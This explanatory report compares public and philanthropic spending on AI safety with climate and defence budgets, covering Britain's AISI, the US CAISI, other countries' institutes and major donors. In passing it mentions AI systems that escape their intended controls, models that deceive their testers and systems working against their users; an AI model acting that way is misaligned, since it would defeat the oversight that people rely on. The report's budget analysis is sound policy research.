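# Government spending on AI safety compared with spending on climate and defence

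## What counts as AI safety spending, and what counts as public investment?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Since November 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

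Governments spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, and far more on climate programmes and defence. Whether these budgets can be compared fairly depends on what each figure includes. For example, a total for AI safety may or may not include research on biased hiring software, while tax relief for solar farms may make up much of a total for climate.

### The narrow and the broad sense

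A narrow definition of AI safety spending covers research, testing and oversight meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. A broader definition adds work on fairness, privacy, reliability, AI-related cyber and biological defence, and general AI regulation. Both exclude capabilities spending, which goes towards making AI systems more capable and includes the computing they run on.

Some cases are easy to sort. Testing whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen is narrow safety work. So is alignment research, which looks for ways to make models follow their makers' intentions. A grant to study whether a lending algorithm treats ethnic groups alike counts as safety spending only in the broad sense. So does an AI tool that spots intruders in a hospital's network, because the danger comes from the intruders and not from the AI.

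Other cases are less clear. Alignment research often improves the product too. Training models on human ratings, for example, began largely as safety work and then helped to make chatbots good enough to sell. CAISI's budget is also mixed. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, splits the extra money that the White House wants for the office. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, and to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Most of the $11 million fits the narrow sense, although measuring a Chinese model's performance also serves commercial rivalry. Only some of the $5 million fits, and the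 split is too coarse to show how much.

The total depends heavily on the definition used. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $56.0 million for all the agency's AI work in that year and a further $88.0 million for cybersecurity and privacy. The cybersecurity line covers computer security in general, and only an unknown share of it concerns AI, so even the broad sense of AI safety spending should not include all of it. Counting both lines in full would give $144 million, about fourteen times the figure for CAISI alone.

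Much public AI money is not safety spending in either sense. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported a pledge far larger than any safety budget, but the money is for using AI in science.

### From request to payment

Public money in the United States passes through several stages, each with its own figure. CAISI's funding for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on October 1, 2026, is an example.

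A budget request is the amount a government asks its legislature to provide. NIST requested $73.0 million for AI, an increase of $17.0 million, with nearly all of the increase going to CAISI. Official papers give different totals for that office. The House Science Committee's paper lists $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of NIST slides, lists $28 million. The difference seems to be an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million that the higher figure includes.

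An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may set a funding ceiling, but doesn't provide the money. The executive branch created CAISI, which still lacks formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorize the office. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet tell how much the office needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the right level might be higher still, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

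An appropriation is a law that provides the money. CAISI received one for fiscal 2026 despite having no authorization, so the stages do not always come in order. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the accompanying direction to provide "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of AI money for CAISI. People who repeat these figures often omit that the first is a minimum and the second a maximum. NIST's slides list the office's starting point as $11 million.

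Congress had still not decided on fiscal 2027 funding in November 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described ongoing negotiations and a stopgap funding law due to expire on December 11. Such laws generally hold agencies at the previous year's rate, as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025) did a year earlier, so a requested increase has to wait. The request is also not a good guide to the outcome. The White House asked for $854.0 million for all of NIST, while the House's draft came to $1,299.8 million.

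An outlay is money paid out in a given year. Before paying, an agency has to obligate the money by signing a contract, awarding a grant or otherwise binding itself to pay. In fiscal 2025 NIST's main research account received $857.2 million, obligated $843.9 million and had $81.0 million left at the end of the year, part of it from earlier years. Within that account, the programme that covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology received $154.1 million and obligated $138.6 million. For fiscal 2026 the agency expected to receive $203.4 million in new money and obligate $223.3 million, using funds carried over to cover the difference. Comparing one agency's appropriations with another's obligations can therefore show a gap of about a tenth that is due only to the difference in accounting measures.

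Multi-year totals cause much larger errors. PolicyRisk, a service that analyses bills, adds the authorization for CAISI up to $120 million over six years. That averages $20 million a year, which is double the $10 million of fiscal 2026, not twelve times as much. Congress would still have to appropriate each instalment, and the section that authorizes the office would lapse five years after enactment, which could well be before the sixth year ends. FedScoop describes another draft bill, with $100 million a year for three years. Its $300 million total is only two and a half times that of the first bill, although its annual amount is five times as large.

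### The forms that public investment takes

Governments can back a goal without writing a cheque for research, and the published figures measure different things depending on the form.

| Form | What the published figure usually measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Awards to universities and laboratories, often for several years at once | A study of how to detect deception in AI models |
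| In-house staff | Yearly salaries and running costs | Engineers at an AI safety institute |
| Regulation | The regulator's own budget | Officials who enforce the EU's AI Act |
| Deployment subsidies | Payments towards each unit built or bought | A household grant for a heat pump |
| Tax credits | An estimate of the revenue the treasury gives up | Tax relief for a new wind farm |
| Loans and guarantees | Either the sum lent or the loss the government expects | A loan to a battery factory |
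| Procurement | Either the money obligated or the contract's maximum value | Fighter aircraft, or software for an army |

The same loan programme can be accurately reported with two very different figures. If a government lends $1 billion and expects to lose 5 percent of it, borrowers receive $1 billion, but the expected cost to taxpayers is $50 million. Many tax credits have no ceiling, so their cost depends on how many people claim them and isn't known in advance.

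Procurement figures can mislead even more. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) collected the 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, but the contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, nearly thirteen times as much. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value. Much of that value may never be spent, because the contracts with the highest potential value set their prices order by order.

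For regulation, by contrast, spending figures understate what a government does, by an amount that is hard to estimate. A government that requires companies to test their models may produce more safety work than one that pays for the tests itself, but the companies bear the cost of testing, and the public budget includes only the cost of the officials who check compliance.

### Why most climate and defence money is not research

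Most climate spending goes to deployment, which means building or buying known technology such as wind turbines, rail lines or home insulation. Deployment can absorb very large sums because each new turbine costs about as much as the last and does about as much good. Research depends on a limited number of trained people and promising ideas, so doubling its budget does not double the findings.

Defence budgets go largely to people, equipment and operations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft for fiscal 2027, begins with about $116.5 billion for pay and related costs for active-duty members of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. No AI safety institute has a comparable expense. AI safety work is closer to strategic research, meaning government research and development pursued for national power or security, such as weapons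 research and the Apollo programme.

Accounts that fund research often fund other things as well. Congress held fiscal 2025 funding at the 2024 level, but the White House estimated research and development funding for that year at 5 percent below the actual 2024 amount. Blevins, Angert and colleagues (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, suggest as one possible explanation that agencies moved money to other activities within the same accounts. An appropriation, even to a science agency, is therefore only an upper bound on the research it funds.

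### Why there is no official figure for AI safety

Official statistics on research follow the Frascati Manual, a handbook from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. To qualify as research, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to pass on or reproduce. Statisticians divide research into basic research, applied research and experimental development. They also sort government research budgets by objective into fourteen categories, including defence, energy, environment and health.

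AI has no heading there, let alone AI safety, so a grant for alignment research is counted under a larger category such as the general advancement of knowledge. Some safety work would not be counted at all, because the manual excludes routine testing and the enforcement of rules. An institute's first attempt to measure whether a model can deceive its testers counts as research, but the hundredth run of the same test probably does not, although it may be just as useful for safety. The main American survey also has no heading for AI. It breaks federal research down by agency and by field, including computer and information sciences, and the data in its May 2026 edition ended with fiscal 2024.

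Government spending on AI is hard to count even before safety is separated out. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, tried to trace five years of federal funding for AI research and blamed the difficulty on "the absence of standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" (SCSP 2024). More than 200 research programmes are spread across many agencies, and stopgap funding laws and late budgets make it hard to tell how much each one receives. SCSP estimated the total at roughly $3 billion a year, compared with a target of $32 billion set by a national commission in 2021.

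Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds up individual federal awards, including grants, contracts and a flexible type of agreement common in defence. It counts an award's obligations only from the point at which AI-related activity first appears in it, and corrects for money that agencies later took back. The total for 2024 is about $5.9 billion, of which $5.05 billion is grants. That is nearly double SCSP's estimate for about the same time, but both figures may be right, because SCSP starts from what agencies report as AI research, while the AI Index starts from awards that involve AI for any purpose. The report presents its European results separately because it had no systematic data on grants there and many European contracts state only a maximum value.

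None of these methods separates safety spending from other AI spending. Stanford HAI sorts US spending by agency. Denford and colleagues search contracts for the words "artificial intelligence", which returns contracts for targeting systems as well as contracts for testing them. Estimating AI safety spending requires reading budgets and grant lists line by line and judging the purpose of each item.

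Climate aid has a system for recording that judgement, called the Rio markers. Donor governments that report to the OECD use them to score each project. On the marker for cutting emissions, a project scores two if this is its principal objective, one if it is a significant but secondary objective, and zero if it is not an objective. Donors score their own projects, which encourages generous scoring, and they differ in how much of a project that scores one they count as climate finance. But outsiders can look up a project's score and dispute it. A similar marker would suit AI safety better than a new research heading because it could cover regulation and staff as well as grants. A score of two would roughly match the narrow sense.

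### What a fair comparison has to match

Until governments adopt something similar, any comparison between AI safety and another field has to answer three questions for itself.

Spending figures are comparable only if they describe the same kind of money. NIST's $56.0 million for AI in fiscal 2026 can be compared with its $90.0 million for quantum science, because both are appropriations to one agency for research, measurement and standards. Neither can be compared with the potential value of a defence contract.

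The gap between public and private investment in AI depends on the periods compared. Stanford HAI compared $20.4 billion of American public investment, accumulated from 2013 to 2024, with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The private sum is 14 times as large as the public total for all those years, and almost 50 times as large as public investment in 2024 only.

Safety research is meant to prevent harm from a technology rather than advance one, as quantum research does. NIST's research on fires and disaster resilience is a closer match. The same NIST table lists $51.2 million for that research in fiscal 2026, about five times the most that Congress allowed for CAISI.

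## How much do governments spend on AI safety?

Governments spend roughly $120 million a year on AI safety in the narrow sense and something like $450 million in the broad sense, assuming Britain spreads the package it announced in October 2026 over three years. Britain pays for about four-fifths of the narrow total and seven-tenths of the broad one, so both depend heavily on how one reads British budget papers.

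### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a task force that the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million. In October 2025, Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published research plans that give AISI £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million a year from then until March 2030 (DSIT, 2025).

A footnote describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", so the plan had no room for growth. The amount also does not rise with prices. Inflation of 2 percent a year would reduce the value of the final year's £60 million to about £56.5 million in 2026/27 money. DSIT's research budget as a whole grows faster than inflation over the same period. It totals £58.5 billion over the four years, and AISI gets about 0.4 percent of it. The Met Office, the national weather service, gets six times as much as AISI from the same budget, and the programme that maintains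 Britain's measurement standards gets more than twice as much.

These are planned budgets, and actual spending may differ. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and give more to those that do well.

A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards, a 50% increase on the £240 million already planned. The Treasury issued the statement on 24 October, four days before the Budget.

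The Treasury attached no number of years to the £120 million. Nor did the press reports, although one of them, Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, gives a period for some smaller items, such as £23 million "over three years" for an AI Economics Institute. The missing period matters a good deal to AISI's annual budget:

| If the £120 million lasts | Extra per year | AISI's yearly budget |
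|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million |

Three years is the most natural guess, because the next financial year starts in April 2027 and DSIT's existing plans end three years later. But the government published nothing with the announcement to show that Britain has tripled AISI's budget, or that AISI now has £180 million a year.

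### The rest of the October 2026 package

The whole package is much larger than the part for AI safety. On the day of the Budget, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total at more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms". Two days earlier, Stan had counted just over £600 million. Part of the difference is £40 million for a unit to deal with rogue AI systems and £24 million for the computer security of public services. Koopman lists both, but neither was among the security measures in the Treasury's statement.

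| Item | Amount | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Narrow sense |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Narrow sense |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Broad sense only |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Broad sense only |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Broad sense only |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and local authorities | £24 million | Broad sense at most |
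| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60 million | Neither |
| Research procurement from British AI companies | £60 million | Neither |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Neither |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Neither |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Neither |

The National Agentic Security Unit will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Its funding counts as AI safety spending in the narrow sense because the danger comes from the AI system itself. It is also a new kind of public spending, since AISI mostly studies models before or shortly after their release, while this unit is meant to deal with incidents involving systems already in use. Some of its work may turn out to be ordinary computer security, because an AI agent that has escaped its controls can look the same from outside as one that a criminal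 has deployed.

The £165 million for biosecurity is harder to classify. Of this, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million will go to wider surveillance and to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against priority pathogens. AI could help someone make a pathogen, so better detection reduces one of the severe harms that the narrow definition covers. But the laboratory would be just as useful against a natural outbreak, so the government would have reason to pay for it even if no AI model had ever posed a biological risk.

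By the same test, the two cyber programmes count as AI safety spending in the broad sense. The vulnerability centre will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend it. Both are partly a response to attackers who use AI. Stan cites the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had just told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 new flaws in public-sector systems. The £24 million for hospitals, schools and councils has the weakest link to AI, and a strict count could leave it out.

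OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, presumably valued at the prices they charge customers. That is more than the government's contribution, but it should not be counted as public spending because it comes from companies.

The rows add up to £160 million in the narrow sense and £479 million in the broad sense. So less than a quarter of the £700 million is for AI safety as most people in the field would understand it. The Treasury statement also includes £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs, which doesn't count as AI safety in either sense.

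### British research grants

Several British grant programmes have their own headline figures, but adding them all to AISI's budget would count some money twice. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund, run by AISI, that pays up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. The Alignment Project, also led by AISI, started in July 2025 with £15 million for outside research on keeping advanced AI under control. Its backers include companies, philanthropists and a Canadian research body, so only part of the £15 million is British public money. AISI's share of both programmes presumably comes out of the roughly £60 million it receives each year.

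The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure, has a separate budget. DSIT plans to give it £220 million in 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30. Most of that is for work unrelated to AI safety. The exception is Safeguarded AI, a programme for which ARIA set aside £59 million. It aims to check an AI system's proposed actions mathematically before anyone relies on them. Researchers write a formal model of the part of the world in which the system will act, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must not happen there. A second program then has to prove, to a stated probability, that the system's plan stays within those limits. The £59 million covers several years, so it would come to about £20 million a year over three years, or about £12 million a year over five.

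Government money for the security of AI systems is smaller and easier to misclassify. Sims, writing in the trade magazine *Security Matters*, reported an initial £8.22 million for a Laboratory for AI Security Research. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's science laboratory, two universities and AISI. The laboratory's stated purpose is to strengthen Britain's cyber resilience, so its funding counts as AI safety spending in the broad sense. It was also designed to attract industry money, so later totals may mix public and private funds.

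### The United States

CAISI's funding is small for a federal office and small compared with AISI's. The fiscal 2026 law provides at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, of which up to $10 million is for CAISI. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, gives AISI's extra £120 million as $161 million. At that exchange rate, AISI's basic £60 million is about $81 million. Britain therefore spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does, though its economy is about one-eighth the size.

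The money also came late. The president signed the law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the budget year, according to the budget newsletter writer fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The House had passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Those votes are weak evidence of support for CAISI, because the same law funds the Justice Department, NASA and the census.

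The other $45 million or so at NIST pays for measurement science and standards, including a voluntary framework that organisations use to manage AI risks. This is safety spending in the broad sense, but some of it, such as work on measuring a model's abilities and limits, is similar to CAISI's own work. Whether such work counts as safety spending in the narrow or the broad sense depends partly on which office employs the researcher.

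For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. According to the slides by Gates and Szakal, part of the increase is meant to speed up innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad, which is not safety work. Spending on AI safety, narrowly defined, will therefore rise by less than $17 million even if Congress grants the full request.

The increase would also come from a shrinking budget. The White House wants to cut NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's share would rise from 1.3 percent to 3.8 percent, and other laboratory work would lose about $132 million. The House's draft gives NIST about $446 million more in total than the White House requested, but it gives the laboratories $725.4 million, which is $3.8 million less than requested. The House adds $274.6 million for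 local projects chosen by members of Congress and $175 million for a programme that advises small manufacturers.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for everything the bill covers. Its opening summary lists AI, quantum science and weather among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other science agencies, but gives no separate amount for AI. Congress had not settled the final amounts as of November 2026, so the $10 million for fiscal 2026 remains the latest enacted figure for CAISI.

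In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories sent House appropriators a letter asking Congress to increase funding for NIST's AI work and for CAISI above fiscal 2026 levels, without specifying an amount (ARI, 2026). The other signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the safety research group FAR.AI and the software company Workday.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the office, $8 million less than the White House requested for fiscal 2027. It would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee backed the bill unanimously, Roll Call reported. Obernolte thought the office would have too many responsibilities for so little money, but he withdrew his $100 million amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure, and put the question off until the bill was ready for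 a full House vote.

Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove the bill's limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the office may hire. He conceded that the right number was unclear and withdrew that amendment too. The hiring limit could matter as much as the money, since an office that tests advanced models spends much of its budget on people who could earn far more at the companies that build those models.

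Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have also drafted a wider AI bill that would establish CAISI in law, set safety provisions for the most advanced models and override many state AI laws. Many state governments object to the override. If CAISI's legal basis ends up depending on this bill, the dispute over state laws may delay its funding, even though that dispute has little to do with testing.

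The committee approved several other AI bills on the same day. One would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, which counts as broad safety work and in some cases as narrow safety work. Another would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power and data. Obernolte promotes it as a way to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but most of its users will be doing other kinds of research, so its cost belongs under capabilities or general science spending.

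### American research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research, has run one programme that fits the narrow sense of AI safety well. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, opened in 2023 with about $20 million, paid for research on guaranteeing that machine-learning systems stay within safe limits. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, supplied part of the money. NSF also supports work on fairness, privacy and reliability through its general computer science grants, but nobody publishes a total for that work.

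The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, has paid for safety-related work for longer. Its GARD programme developed defences against inputs designed to fool image recognition, such as stickers that make a system misidentify a vehicle. A later programme, AI Quantified, looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. DARPA wants weapons and intelligence systems that work under attack, which is safety in the broad sense that includes reliability. The mathematics, like ARIA's, could still be useful to people worried about much more capable systems.

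A fair estimate of either agency's annual spending on AI safety would require reading its individual awards. The totals below therefore leave out both agencies and understate the American contribution.

### The European Union and other countries

Budgets outside Britain and the United States are smaller and less certain. Most of the amounts below date from when each body was founded and may have changed since.

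The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. When the Commission created it in 2024, the press reported that it would start with €46.5 million from existing programmes. It soon had more than 125 staff. Only one of its units works specifically on AI safety, while others handle general compliance, support for European AI companies and the use of AI for public purposes. Nearly all of its spending on regulation counts as safety spending in the broad sense, but its support for companies doesn't count in either sense. A contract for technical help with evaluating models for risks such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control clearly counts in the narrow sense. The Commission invited bids for it in 2025, at a value of about €9 million over several years.

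Canada provides the clearest figure. Its 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, for a national AI safety institute, which opened that November. The C$50 million was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which paid for computing power.

Australia announced in late 2025 that it would set up an AI safety institute with A$29.9 million in funding. Australian budgets usually state four-year totals, which would make this about A$7.5 million a year. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had received S$50 million in 2022. Much of the centre's work concerns privacy and secure data sharing, so its whole budget counts as AI safety spending only under a broad definition.

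In March 2024, India's government approved 10,372 crore rupees (more than $1.2 billion) for its five-year IndiaAI Mission. About 0.2 percent of that, 20.46 crore rupees or roughly half a million dollars a year, was for "safe and trusted AI". The institute that came out of it works through universities and other partners, and the sum does not include their own spending.

Japan's AI safety institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government laboratory. Much of the cost of both institutes, including offices, computing and staff on loan from other agencies, is hard to separate from the budgets of these larger state bodies.

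China has no single institute of the same kind. In February 2025 a group of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and a state research academy for information technology, presented itself abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association. It has published no budget. State-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory publish research on evaluating and controlling advanced models. Central and local governments pay for much of the laboratories' work, but neither the laboratories nor the ministries report how much of that money goes to safety. Chinese public spending on AI safety could be a few million dollars a year or several times what the United States spends. It could also include a great deal of work on controlling political content, which Chinese regulators treat as a safety matter but the narrow definition excludes.

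### A yearly total

The table converts these amounts to dollars at $1.34 to the pound and rounded rates for other currencies. The low column includes only narrow spending and excludes the October 2026 package. The high column includes spending in the broad sense and spreads the whole package over three years.

| Country or body | Low total, narrow sense ($ million a year) | High total, broad sense ($ million a year) |
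|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | 81 | 134 |
| UK: Safeguarded AI | 16 | 26 |
| UK: other safety items in the October 2026 package | 0 | 161 |
| US: CAISI (low), all AI work at NIST (high) | 10 | 55 |
| EU: safety contracts (low), whole AI Office (high) | 3 | 54 |
| Canada | 7 | 7 |
| Australia | 5 | 5 |
| Singapore | 0 | 8 |
| India | under 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **about 120** | **about 450** |

Actual spending could be higher than the high column, because the table omits Japan, South Korea, China, NSF and DARPA. It could also be slightly lower than the low column, which includes all of CAISI's $10 million, because CAISI may spend less than that or use some of it on commercial competition.

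The largest known uncertainty is the timing of the British package. If the government spends it in two years, the high total rises by about $107 million a year. If it takes four, the total drops by about $54 million a year. Spread over three years, the package's new money for AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit would also add about $72 million a year to the narrow total, bringing it to more than $190 million from 2027.

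The totals are so small that a single decision can change them substantially. If Congress had adopted Obernolte's $100 million a year and appropriated it in full, narrow spending worldwide would have risen by three-quarters. If a future British government closed AISI, the low total would fall by two-thirds.

Some public support for AI safety has no budget line of its own. Other programmes pay for the government supercomputers that AISI can use, and several institutes borrow staff from other agencies. Regulators also spend time on AI without recording it separately. A data protection authority that investigates a chatbot, or a medicines agency that reviews a diagnostic system, is doing safety work in the broad sense within its ordinary budget. Across dozens of countries, this work could add up to more than the spending of all the institutes combined, but no government has published the staff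 hours needed to check.

Classified spending could exceed all the spending in the table. Intelligence and defence agencies have strong reasons to study how AI models fail, how an enemy could corrupt them and what foreign models can do. The US National Security Agency has had an AI Security Center since 2023, and GCHQ's role in the British laboratory suggests that it does similar work. The United States publishes only a total for its national intelligence programme, which has recently exceeded $70 billion a year. One-thousandth of that would be $70 million, seven times CAISI's budget. Most of this work probably protects the agencies' own systems, which would make it AI safety in the broad sense, but outsiders cannot check the amount or the purpose.

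## How much do philanthropists and AI companies spend on AI safety?

Philanthropists gave roughly $500 million to $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably commit between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion in 2026, more than ten times what governments spend on AI safety, narrowly defined. AI companies' safety spending is much harder to estimate and could be from about $400 million to $3 billion in 2026.

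### The main funders

The most complete list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a donation platform that is itself on the list. The figures below date from November 1, 2026, and many are Manifund's best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
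| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

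Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it moves is in grants that those donors make on its recommendation. SFF distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and in 2026 also some of Moskovitz's. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

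### Testing the total

Some money appears twice in the table, but removing every possible overlap would cut the 2026 total by only about $50 million, or less than 3 percent. BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant round. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and promised about $5 million to the first Lightcone round, and Coefficient's billion may include those sums.

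Mixing funders' figures with recipients' figures increases the risk of double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research group's principal supporters. Adding FAR.AI's total to the table would count much of the same money twice.

Counting grants for other purposes distorts the total more. OpenAI announced that its foundation would invest at least $1 billion over a year, but that covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as "AI resilience". In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* put the resilience grants nearing completion at more than $130 million. Resilience includes biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people, so much of this is safety spending only in the broad sense. Manifund's figure of $250 million is an estimate, and the OpenAI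 Foundation had not published a list of the grants by November.

The foundation also has almost no grant record to judge a forecast by. It gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Some of its giving since then is unrelated to safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $50 million for local charities across the United States and another $50 million committed for 2026.

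Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit on all its funding, including for animal welfare and democracy. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient combines a $324.3 million fund for AI with an $85.0 million fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. That may be slightly too low because the description doesn't mention policy work, while $409 million may be slightly too high because it includes the general fund.

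The forecast of $1 billion in AI grants from Coefficient in 2026 is better supported than most of the other forecasts. In May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation alone, plus more from other donors whom Coefficient advises. By September, Coefficient was on track to exceed $1 billion, having committed $352 million in August alone. Outsiders can't yet check this grant by grant, because Coefficient's public database showed only $287 million for 2026 on November 1. The database omits the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

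Coefficient's billion dollars is a commitment that recipients will spend over several years. In government budget terms, it is closer to an obligation (money committed) than to an outlay (money paid out). Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years, and the data group Epoch AI will get $68 million over three.

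Different extrapolations have changed the estimated total considerably. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gave a forecast of about $350 million for the year. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. For AISTOF, Manifund forecasts $40 million in the bulletin but estimates $25 million in Trace, its own grants database. Manifund acknowledges that Trace relies on guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

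Forecasts can also be too low. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

| Adjustment to the 2026 total | Reduction ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Remove all possible overlaps | 50 |
| Count only the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million | 120 |
| Hold Macroscopic at its 2025 level | 70 |
| Count only what Astralis had raised by August | 40 |
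| Use the Trace estimate for AISTOF | 15 |
| Count one year of Coefficient's grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI | 190 |
| **Total** | **485** |

The last adjustment assumes that Resolution spends its money over three years. Together, the adjustments reduce the 2026 total to about $1.4 billion. The 2025 total, using Coefficient's own figure, is a little over $500 million. Both totals leave out many individual donors and some smaller foundations, such as the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7 million in grants for 2025.

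### Growth since 2014

Older estimates are useful as history, but they don't form a single series. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes, and at $6.56 million in 2016. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017, although later summaries often give about $9 million. It counted money in the year the work was done and included company researchers at a cost of roughly $300,000 each.

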